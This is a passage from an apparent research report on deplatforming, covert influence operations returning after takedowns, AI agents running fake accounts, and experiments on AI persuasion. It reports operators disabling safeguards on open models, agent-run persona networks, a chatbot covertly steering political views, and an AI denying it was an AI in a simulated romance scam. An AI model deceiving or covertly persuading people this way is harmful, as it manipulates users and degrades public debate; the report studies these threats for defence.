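Parler's users had already left the mainstream and could choose from several similar sites. Members of r/The_Donald lost Reddit's search, its front page and its millions of passing readers, which no standalone website could replace. The Reddit comparison also counts only people who post, while Nielsen's software records silent reading too. A community could lose most of its posters but keep most of its readers, and the Reddit data would not show that the readers stayed. No study has measured the same ban both ways, so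 it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the type of ban rather than the type of data.

### Whether the remaining members become more hostile

Researchers measure hostility with classifiers, which are programs that score text for insults, threats or slurs. The classifiers and thresholds differ between studies, so only changes within a study are comparable.

Among posts on thedonald.win that mentioned the community's favourite enemies, such as "leftists", the toxic share rose from about 3% to 4%. Matched users' own share of toxic posts rose by about a third, so self-selection cannot be the whole explanation. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no significant similar change in the incel community and attribute the rise among Trump supporters to the absence of Reddit's moderation. People may have been writing what they had previously held back, which is a change in behaviour but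 not necessarily in belief. The share of toxic posts on thedonald.win then fell gradually over four months, but the researchers saw no decline among matched users.

Communities also differ in how many members follow. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared two subreddits whose members moved to Voat, a lightly moderated copy of Reddit that closed in 2020. Reddit banned FatPeopleHate, which mocked overweight people, in 2015. In 2018 it banned GreatAwakening, which promoted QAnon, the belief that a secret cabal of child abusers plotted against Trump. The researchers' estimates give these shares of each community:

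| After the ban | GreatAwakening | FatPeopleHate |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit, did not join Voat | 29% | 65% |
| Stayed on Reddit and joined Voat | 29% | 15% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 20% | 4% |
| Left Reddit, did not join Voat | 22% | 16% |

Most members of FatPeopleHate kept using Reddit much as before, while about half of the QAnon members joined Voat. To estimate these shares, Monti and colleagues assumed that nearly all the extra people who joined the matching Voat board within six months came from the banned subreddit. Some probably came from elsewhere, so the true shares of members who moved may be lower.

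Members of both communities generally posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit, but among QAnon members who left Reddit entirely, the most active 1% posted more. On thedonald.win, the most active quarter of matched users cut their posting to about a quarter of its former level. Part of that drop is a statistical effect, since people who post an exceptional amount in one period usually post less in the next. Even so, most of the evidence suggests that bans don't make a community's core more active. Kiwi Farms' core members posted slightly less after the disruption, and only the small group of QAnon devotees clearly posted more.

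The average share of toxic comments rose on Voat, from 28% to 36% among matched QAnon members and from 25% to 35% among matched FatPeopleHate members. QAnon members rebuilt more of their old relationships than FatPeopleHate members did. About 17% of the QAnon pairs who had commented on the same Reddit posts did so again on Voat, far more than chance would produce. Only 9% of the FatPeopleHate pairs did, which chance could explain.

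Monti and colleagues suggest that a conspiracy theory becomes part of its followers' identity in a way that mocking strangers does not. If so, followers of an operation that has built a political community around itself should be more likely to move than followers of one that posts isolated memes. But the QAnon community may have moved more successfully because it had a better place to go. Voat was tiny at the time of the first ban in 2015, whereas by the second ban in 2018 it already had QAnon boards with active members.

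In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) matched 15 million posts on Gettr, a right-wing alternative to Twitter, with 12 million tweets. People banned from Twitter posted much the same content on Gettr as people who still had accounts on both platforms, but they were more likely to stay on Gettr. In the funnel formula, a ban reduces the number of people who see an operation's public posts, but may raise the share who stay once they have moved.

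Hostility may also be a temporary reaction. The quarter of Facebook users who had seen most of the removed organisations' posts initially saw and wrote more hateful content after the removals, but within two months they were seeing and writing less than before. New members of Kiwi Farms wrote posts that were 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual for about two weeks, after which their posts were no more toxic than everyone else's.

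*Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users* (Buntain and Snegovaya, 2025) followed 1,778 Twitter users who had answered a survey on their politics. Immediately after Twitter's bans of January 2021, they shared news from more partisan sources, but over the following year they moved back towards the centre. Similar accounts on Reddit did not follow this pattern. Conservatives were less likely than others to remain active on Twitter. If the people who left had the strongest views, part of the apparent shift towards the centre may be due to their departure.

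Communities with no connection to a ban can also become more toxic. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) examines six ordinary Voat boards, including those for jokes, games and technology, through four waves of Reddit bans. The boards' average toxicity score doubled from about 0.12 in late 2015 to 0.24 in mid-2018, then stayed near that level. Newcomers usually made up 60% to 80% of active users and mostly replied to each other. Only about 3% of them became as well connected as the leading existing members, so they seem to have changed the boards by outnumbering existing members.

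After 2018, newcomers and older members mixed more, but by then hostility was normal. Tomašević and colleagues conclude that Reddit had shifted part of the burden of its bans onto Voat, and they recommend that receiving sites limit new accounts in the weeks after a large ban.

Researchers could not tell which newcomers came from Reddit, and a site that advertised light moderation might have become more hostile even without them. The technology board was barely more toxic than its Reddit equivalent, so an influx did not have the same effect everywhere.

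### Bans inside a messaging app

Communities have used messaging apps even when moving to public websites. Members of r/Incels organised their move in Discord channels. When Kiwi Farms went offline, its operators used a Telegram channel to announce which web address was working, and its members talked in another. Both Telegram channels were open to anyone, so Vu and colleagues could copy about 525,000 messages from 2,502 people.

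On some days in October and November 2022, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum had before the disruption. Most of the discussion moved back within weeks of the forum's return. The community used Telegram as a temporary meeting place and for announcements, and the companies that had cut off the website had no control over the Telegram channels.

The jihadist networks on Telegram are a different case because the messaging service itself carried out the ban. Islamic State moved its media distribution to Telegram at the end of 2015. Europol, the European Union's police agency, ran operations against jihadist channels there in October 2018 and November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration* (2021), published by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels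 and groups. It found that the 2018 operation had only a modest effect, while the 2019 operation greatly reduced the number of posts and of people posting, and that this reduction had lasted until the paper was written.

The difference seems to have depended more on which accounts Telegram removed than on how many. Telegram disabled 3,276 accounts and bots on a single day in December 2018, more than in the comparable spike of November 2019, according to the BBC's *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019), by researchers who map jihadist networks, argues that earlier removals deleted mainly the outer channels that journalists and commentators could find, and left the core network intact.

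In November 2019, Telegram and Europol targeted the distribution network of the Nashir News Agency, which publishes Islamic State's official propaganda. Hundreds of its channels disappeared and had not recovered three weeks later, when CTC, a counter-terrorism centre at the US military academy, interviewed a Europol official. In an interview quoted by GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, the official said Europol had spent years flagging individual items to Telegram and gradually building a working relationship with the company.

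Islamic State still published some statements during the operation. A separate CREST article, written afterward, describes Telegram as still the most important online hub for jihadists.

This is the best evidence that a ban can work inside a messaging app, but the conditions were favourable. Telegram can read what its channels publish, so it could find and remove them, which Signal could not do. The dataset also does not distinguish a channel that closes from one that reopens behind an invitation link the researchers never receive.

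### What researchers cannot follow

The studies of Reddit communities depend on the communities having moved to sites whose posts anyone can copy. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose r/The_Donald and r/Incels partly because their leaders had moved them to public websites. They note that studying members scattered across loosely connected private channels would have raised further technical and ethical problems.

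Private groups are hard to study for several reasons. No public index lists WhatsApp groups or invite-only Telegram groups, so researchers cannot draw a representative sample of them. Usernames may not match those on the original platform, because WhatsApp accounts are tied to phone numbers. To see a closed group, a researcher usually has to join it, perhaps under a false identity, and observe people who have not agreed to be studied. If messages are end-to-end encrypted, even a cooperative company cannot supply the text.

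The published research has a selection problem because it mostly covers communities that moved together, openly and under recognised leaders. A community that broke up into fifty private chats would be missing from it, and nobody knows whether such communities usually fade or become more committed.

Individual members can drop out of sight in the same way. Monti and colleagues estimate that 22% of GreatAwakening's members left Reddit without joining Voat. These people may have lost interest in QAnon or moved to Telegram, and the data can't show which. In their review of earlier work, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe explosive growth in far-right Telegram networks at the same time as mass bans on mainstream platforms. Some banned users clearly did move there, but the timing alone doesn't show how many.

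Communities that move to private channels probably also lose newcomers, since strangers find a closed group even less easily than an alternative website. Invitations from friends could offset some of this loss. The findings on hostility apply less reliably to private channels. Private groups lack outside moderation, as thedonald.win did, but they may consist of relatives or colleagues who restrain each other.

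The Parler study comes closest to getting around the problem. It counted Telegram among the fringe services, and Nielsen's software recorded when people used it without needing access to their messages. A similar phone panel, run before and after a large ban, could show whether a banned community's followers spend more time in messaging apps than similar people do, but not which groups they joined or what they read there.

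## How covert operators return after a takedown

After a takedown, a covert operation can return with new accounts for as long as somebody is willing to pay for it. Meta calls this "reconstitution". Paid staff run the accounts, some of which they buy from dealers, and AI agents have recently begun to run a few. By contrast, the communities that Reddit and Cloudflare pushed out survived because their members wanted to keep talking to one another.

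### What survives a removal

| | Banned community | Covert operation |
|---|---|---|
| What the removal destroys | The meeting place, its archive and some of the ties between members | Accounts and Pages, with their age and followers |
| What is left | The most committed members | Staff, client, written material, software, and websites or channels elsewhere |
| Who pays to rebuild | Volunteers, mostly with their time | A government, party or company |
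| How the audience finds it again | Leaders announce a new address | Through a familiar name, or a website or channel that the removal did not touch |

Of the findings from the migration studies, the loss of newcomers applies best to covert operations, because strangers cannot find a removed Page, whoever ran it. The findings about commitment and hostility apply to an operation's followers but not to its staff, who write what the client orders and don't leave just because moving is a nuisance.

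Removing influence operations early probably matters at least as much as removing communities early. In 2026, Meta removed a Russian network built around a fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute". The network had spent about $6,400 on adverts, but only about 200 accounts followed its Pages and another 200 followed its Instagram personas. With so few followers, the operation would gain little if they found it again.

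An operation with a larger following can return under its old name, which lets both followers and investigators find it, or under a new name, which hides it from investigators but loses its followers. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan created reserve accounts for its fake news brands so that a brand could continue after Meta removed its main account.

### Displacement without an end

Meta's August 2026 report concludes that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them". Much of the evidence comes from outside politics. Police pressure on scam compounds in Southeast Asia coincided with new activity elsewhere, including Sri Lanka, where authorities arrested more than a thousand foreigners. Spyware companies returned under new names after sanctions or lawsuits. Meta removed about 9,000 accounts and other assets of a terrorist organisation that was trying to re-establish itself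 on its platforms.

These are individual cases, and Meta gives no figure for the share of removed operations that come back. It would struggle to produce one, because it can't tell an operation that gave up from one that returned unnoticed. The cases do support a weaker claim, which Meta also makes, that a takedown makes an operator's work harder without necessarily stopping it. To make it harder still, Meta removes a network all at once instead of account by account, since a single surviving Page could direct followers to the replacements.

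### Doppelganger in 2026

Meta first reported on Doppelganger in 2022. *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration* (2023) reports that Meta was still blocking thousands of the operation's web domains and its attempts to run new accounts. By late 2024 the operation had come to rely on volume, producing large numbers of its crude picture adverts.

In late January 2026 the adverts suddenly stopped for more than a month. They resumed in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, ahead of its election. The adverts accused the opposition Tisza party of shady deals with Brussels, and Meta removed them before the vote. In late May the operation returned to targeting France and Germany, but not Israel, another of its usual targets.

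The organisations behind Doppelganger were also running smaller campaigns. These organisations include the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded in 2019. Meta found that Doppelganger and a recent ANO Dialog network had outsourced work to the same contractor.

| Campaign | Audience | What Meta removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
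| Fake local news brands (Social Design Agency) | European Union, Ukraine | 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 4 Instagram accounts | About 1,300 |
| Support for the "Strong Armenia" party (ANO Dialog) | Armenia and Armenians abroad | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | About 9,600 on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram |
| Opinion polls with leading questions (ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm) | Moldova, United States, Ukraine, several African countries | 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 groups, 14 Instagram accounts | About 8,000 on Facebook and 900 on Instagram |

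The follower counts add up to about 30,000, though some accounts may be counted more than once and some may be fake. That is a small audience for three international campaigns. But unlike the main Doppelganger campaign, the offshoots had followers an operator could direct to another service.

Meta attributes the split to years of defensive pressure, which it says also lowers the quality of the campaigns. Meta does not explain the halt in January. The client may have changed its orders. *The Bear Necessities*, by Google threat analysts Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026), describes a Russian influence effort that is turning from the war in Ukraine back to its older global aims. It also cites US sanctions documents that identify Russia's Presidential Administration as the sponsor of Doppelganger's contractors. A sponsor interested in the Hungarian and Armenian elections might have ordered new campaigns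 for them even if Meta had never blocked an advert. The published evidence can't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Contractors who keep working

The Russian operation "Stop News" is an example of a contractor adjusting after exposure. OpenAI first reported on it in October 2024. *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes how OpenAI later banned a new set of accounts that wrote for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. The operators now generated far fewer of the images they had become known for after the first reports, and they had ChatGPT write scripts for short news videos. They also wrote prompts for video tools apparently made by other companies, so OpenAI could cut off only part of their production.

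The operators attracted few readers after they returned. In August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Its YouTube and TikTok channels, which used an AI-generated newsreader, had about 1,900 followers each. OpenAI also lowered its rating of how far the operation had spread beyond its own accounts, but that doesn't mean the first ban weakened it, because the original rating relied on "partnerships" with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to insert their articles.

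The ChatGPT accounts behind "Stop News" also wrote adverts for Russian companies, including unlicensed online gambling, which suggests that the operator was a marketing firm selling influence work alongside ordinary advertising. Such a firm can survive on its other customers while it rebuilds. It may also need an audience less than a forum does, if its client pays for the number of posts and not for their effect. "Stop News" kept going with 172 followers.

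Chinese operations have similar suppliers. The *June 2026 Threat Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes accounts that probably belonged to the social media team of a private technology company working for provincial governments. In another case, OpenAI banned a network's ChatGPT accounts. This removed a writing tool but not the network's means of publishing, and some of its X accounts stayed active until the Philippine news site Philstar.com found them independently.

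Staff can also keep running covert operations after their employer shuts down. Meta linked one Russian network it removed in 2026 to people previously suspected of ties to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that closed in 2023. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* traced accounts that promoted the chipmaker Nvidia to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business.

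### Accounts held in stock

The largest known stockpile of accounts comes from a fraud case. Meta disabled about 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing. Someone had used software to create them in bursts and then left them idle, apparently so they would look old and legitimate when a buyer used them. Meta infers that one group makes such accounts and another uses them, but it can't rule out a single group doing both.

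Idle accounts give a platform little behaviour to examine. These accounts were identifiable partly by their names, which were strings of Hindi characters that no Hindi speaker could pronounce, and by signs at registration. A stockpile lets an operator return sooner after a takedown because the replacement accounts already exist.

Political operators also prepare or buy accounts in advance, though nobody has documented a political stockpile of this size. A network run from France and Spain, probably for Russian clients, used some fake profiles that appear to have come from account farms, which are businesses that create accounts to sell. About 184,200 accounts followed the network's Pages. A Russian network aimed at Hungary created Pages months ahead, used some of them to post genuine news, and renamed them all at once just before its campaign began.

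On X, reuse of old accounts seems to be common. For *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, the defence contractor Two Six Technologies trained machine-learning models to identify covert pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts. It found that operators on each side had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts in 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to Cyber Security News. The operators halved their output of posts, improved the quality, and reused older accounts in new campaigns instead of having AI agents create new ones. The figures depend on the models' classifications, since nobody has traced these accounts to a sponsor. If they are roughly right, each network still had several thousand active accounts after three years of removals.

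### Accounts that AI agents run

AI agents could reduce the work of rebuilding by opening accounts, giving them a history and keeping them active. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that this had begun. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) describes campaigns by the Iranian and Chinese states and by two Israeli companies, relying mainly on unnamed US officials and security researchers.

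According to these sources, the operators downloaded Chinese open-source models and in most cases switched off the safeguards that would have made the models refuse. They then used hundreds of agents to open accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, fill them with false political posts and coordinate the messages. The officials called the campaigns crude.

No company can shut down an open model that runs on an operator's own hardware, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. OpenAI could ban "Stop News" from ChatGPT, but it can't do the same to these campaigns. Only the services that carry the accounts can remove them.

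The Iranian campaign worried officials most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, spread memes and anti-Republican views, and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta's August report almost certainly describes the same network, with 79,400 Instagram followers. The network had only four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts, and the report mentions AI only as the source of some of the content. A few people could run 35 accounts by hand, so the follower count is poor evidence that AI agents are good at attracting an audience.

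The same Meta report found no extensive use of agents by hostile operators. The Times investigation, a month later, is compatible with that finding if the agent-run campaigns were few and experimental.

The clearest figures come from IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group founded in 2023. A US security official told the Times that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts, which posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ahead of Israel's election. IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek said instead that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese open-source model (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). He said only about 1,000 of the accounts worked and the agents' comments had little success. He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse such models, and denied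 that IntelEye runs influence campaigns.

If Sellek is right, the agents didn't get past the platforms' registration checks on their own, because somebody else had already opened the accounts. IntelEye would also have bought 10,000 accounts to get 1,000 usable ones, so each working account cost ten times its purchase price. IntelEye is accused of manipulating an election and has reasons to play down its success, but it has no obvious reason to invent a 90% failure rate for accounts it says it bought. The platforms may have blocked the other 9,000, which would be a success for moderation, or the dealer may have sold accounts that didn't work.

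### What counts as an AI swarm

Researchers worry about malicious AI swarms, a more capable threat than these campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the journal *Science*, defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memory, and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. By this definition, the agents also adapt in real time to engagement, the platform and the people they meet. They need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

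Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them easy to recognise. A swarm could hold different conversations in different places and still push one story. Some of this already exists:

| Trait | Seen in political operations | Still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity and memory | Invented people with matching AI-made photos, videos and biographies | Agents that remember what a person told them weeks earlier |
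| Shared objective, varied messages | Clusters of accounts that write a fitting comment under each post | Agents that divide up the work and reassign it themselves |
| Real-time adaptation | Replies that suit the post they answer | Agents that test thousands of messages and change tactics on the results |
| Little human oversight | Agents that open and run accounts, according to US officials | Campaigns that last for months without staff |
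| Several platforms | Campaigns on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X at once | Nothing, since this is routine |

The commenting clusters belonged to an Israeli influence-for-hire network of more than 1,200 accounts, which Meta removed in 2026. In an arrangement its operators called "Mother-Child", automated accounts left AI-generated comments on the posts of a few main accounts to make them look popular. About 248,000 accounts followed the network on Instagram, but Meta does not say how many were real people attracted by the comments.

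*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It describes four levels: people who use AI to write content, AI personas that people direct, agents that adjust a campaign to how people respond, and swarms that revise their own intermediate goals. "Stop News" belongs on the first level and "Mother-Child" on the second. The campaigns in the Times may have reached the third, but the published details don't show whether the agents adjusted to people's responses.

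The researchers expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. People supply local knowledge, established accounts and political judgement, while AI translates, writes variants and keeps personas consistent. If so, moderators carrying out takedowns will still face an opponent with staff and a budget, but with fewer staff per account.

An AI agent's memory would change how operators return after a takedown more than any of its other traits. When a platform removes an account that an employee runs, the employee may forget the details of fifty conversations. An agent's notes on those conversations would stay on the operator's computer, and the agent could use them from a new account within seconds. No published case shows an influence operation doing this, but it requires no technical advance.

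Schroeder, Cha and colleagues also suggest that people who stop trusting public posts may retreat into closed groups. They say these groups can offer better context and safer conversation but expose members to fewer opposing views. This retreat would also put more people in spaces where operators already find it easier to avoid moderation.

### Why a private audience outlasts a public takedown

A public takedown leaves the people already in an operation's private channels where they are. How long they stay depends on two flows:

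members next month = members now x (1 - share who leave) + new arrivals

Suppose a Telegram channel has 10,000 members and 5% of them leave each month. While the public accounts bring in 500 people a month, the channel stays the same size. If a takedown stops all arrivals, the channel still has 9,500 members after one month and about 5,400 (10,000 × 0.95¹²) after a year. It takes more than 13 months to lose half its members.

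Other assumptions give very different results:

| What happens after the takedown | Members after 12 months |
|---|---|
| No arrivals, 5% leave each month | About 5,400 |
| 100 arrivals a month through forwarded messages, 5% leave | About 6,300 |
| No arrivals for two months, then 500 a month again | About 9,400 |
| No arrivals, 10% leave each month | About 2,800 |

An operator who rebuilds within two months loses only 6% of the audience over the year. Doppelganger's pause in early 2026 lasted less than two months. Stockpiled accounts matter mainly because they shorten the gap in arrivals. A takedown has more effect if the company keeps removing the replacements, because that lengthens the gap.

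Members leave at different rates. Suppose a channel has 10,000 members, of whom 4,000 are casual followers who leave at a rate of 11% a month and 6,000 are committed members who leave at 1%. The channel loses 500 people in the first month, the same as if everyone left at 5%. But the losses slow as the casual followers leave, so about 6,300 people remain after a year instead of 5,400. Kiwi Farms lost members unevenly in this way.

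An obvious weakness of the model is that its 5% figure is invented. Member counts also overstate the audience, because some people mute a channel and never open it again. The operation also needs someone to keep writing, so it ends if the client stops paying, even if the members remain.

Operators who still have a private audience can use it to help rebuild a public one. Sadowski and Wahlstrom found that established pro-Russian channels direct followers to new ones. For example, JokerDNR, a persona that poses as an activist hacker, promoted Solntsepek's Telegram channel when the channel launched. Solntsepek is a persona linked to APT44, a hacking group sponsored by Russian military intelligence. An operator with 5,400 people left on Telegram could likewise send them to new Facebook Pages, so that the Pages would start with followers and comments from real people.

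Meta can remove those Pages again, but it can't moderate the channel that promotes them. When it took down the Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan, it removed 96 Instagram accounts with about 77,200 combined followers. The network was also on Telegram, where only Telegram could remove it.

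## What AI persuasion achieves in private conversation

After a takedown, an operator can use an AI persona to try to persuade the people who remain in a private channel. In experiments, AI has shifted opinions in one-to-one text chats, often by more than skilled human persuaders did. Most of these experiments tested open political argument with paid participants. One tested hidden steering over eight weeks, and another simulated a fraud on WhatsApp.

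### How far one conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. The typical chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table gives each persuader's effect relative to that group.

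| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to the debaters' message length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | About 13.9 |

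The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. They improved by about one point, which could be chance. After allowing for chance, the researchers found nobody among the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments who beat the AI's average.

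The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the chats, 2,782 people rated the same proposals. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

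Other experiments find that AI is persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign adverts, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Opinions of candidates seem harder to change than opinions of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment with more than 2,000 people in which a six-minute chat moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale.

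### Facts, speed and accuracy

The AI's main advantage over the debaters was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

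A covert persona faces much the same limit. Anyone who answers a WhatsApp message with 300 words within a second looks like a machine, and participants did rate the slower AI as more human. To pass as human, the persona has to write short messages slowly, which loses most of the AI's advantage over the debaters. The operator would still have a persuader as good as a coached champion debater, available at any hour and in many chats at once.

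An earlier set of experiments tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The researchers then measured how much different techniques added to the effect:

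| Technique | Added shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information made the models only slightly more persuasive, a much smaller gain than many people feared. The models received each participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions details such as age and party. An operator who has chatted with someone for months knows much more, so this result may not apply to long relationships. Telling the models to build rapport by asking about the participant's views, a technique called deep canvassing, worked worse than telling them to be persuasive.

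Choosing among drafts also made an open model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Its effect rose from about 6 points to 9. AI companies cannot cut off operators who run open models like this one.

The techniques that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Across all conversations, 81% of 466,769 claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of techniques would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

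False claims seem to be a side effect of making many claims, not the reason the models persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made a larger share of false claims but did not become more persuasive. However, participants were bad at noticing errors. In the 2026 contests, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether the participant felt the partner had lied. An operator who doesn't care about accuracy therefore loses little during the chat, though a false claim may expose the persona if the target checks it later.

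### When the chatbot hides its aim

The contests measured what happens after a political conversation begins. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. A survey experiment guarantees the first step by paying people to have the conversation.

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. They chose universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, as the issue because few Americans have firm views on it.

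The chatbot secretly argued against the existing views of 1,422 people for eight weeks. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, when it was relevant. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
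|---|---|---|
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Shift on a five-point answer scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The one-point change in support could be zero, since its margin of error runs from -1.6 to 3.7. The three questions combined do show a small effect. One step on a five-point scale equals 25 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so on the larger scale the open conversation moved people about 12 points and the covert argument about one. The 12-point change is close to the AI's result against the debaters, which suggests that the chatbot was persuasive enough and the covert method was the weakness.

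Most conversations gave the chatbot no opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of them, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, but 40% of the group still never saw the argument.

People who did see it were hardly persuaded either. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for them, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Covert chats had a median of 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to persuade them had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views changed no more than other people's.

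Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and to feel that it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not trust it measurably less, and they used it about as much as other participants did.

"Covert" has a narrower meaning here than in an influence operation, because the researchers hid only the chatbot's aim. The participants knew they were talking to an AI and had agreed that they might see persuasive material. An account posing as a friend on Telegram also hides its identity, and it can bring up the economy without waiting for the target to mention it.

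A side experiment by the same researchers found that the chatbot could persuade people while hiding its aim when the conversation was about the relevant topic. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a favourable view of it with some of them. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

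### A week on WhatsApp

Only one of these experiments took place inside a messaging app. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) imitated the trust-building stage of a romance scam, using non-romantic conversations. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI that denied being an AI.

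On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Participants also reported more emotional trust in the AI and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant described it as "a very good listener".

The sample is very small, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The AI and the human partners recommended different apps, which might explain part of the gap. Real scammers have months of practice, so they would probably do better than the university employees did. Installing an app is also a favour to an acquaintance, so it is weak evidence about whether the same acquaintance could change somebody's vote.

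The experiment does show that an AI can pass as a person for a week and hold people's attention better than a briefly trained human. Its participants also had time to grow fond of their partner, an effect the 14-minute contests could not measure. Even if facts work best in a short argument with a stranger, attention and sympathy may matter more over weeks.

All these experiments paired one person with one partner, so they do not measure how much more persuasive several personas are when they agree with one another, as in the fake investment groups on WhatsApp.

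### Advantages and limits outside the laboratory

Patience and language skills give AI an advantage in private chat even when its arguments are no better than a person's. In the 2026 contests, the slowed-down AI averaged 6.4 exchanges per conversation, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in China who spoke no Arabic but used Claude to write to people in Syria in the regional dialect over several days, trying to recruit informants on Uyghur armed units. This was espionage, not an influence operation, but a political operator could cross a language barrier in the same way.

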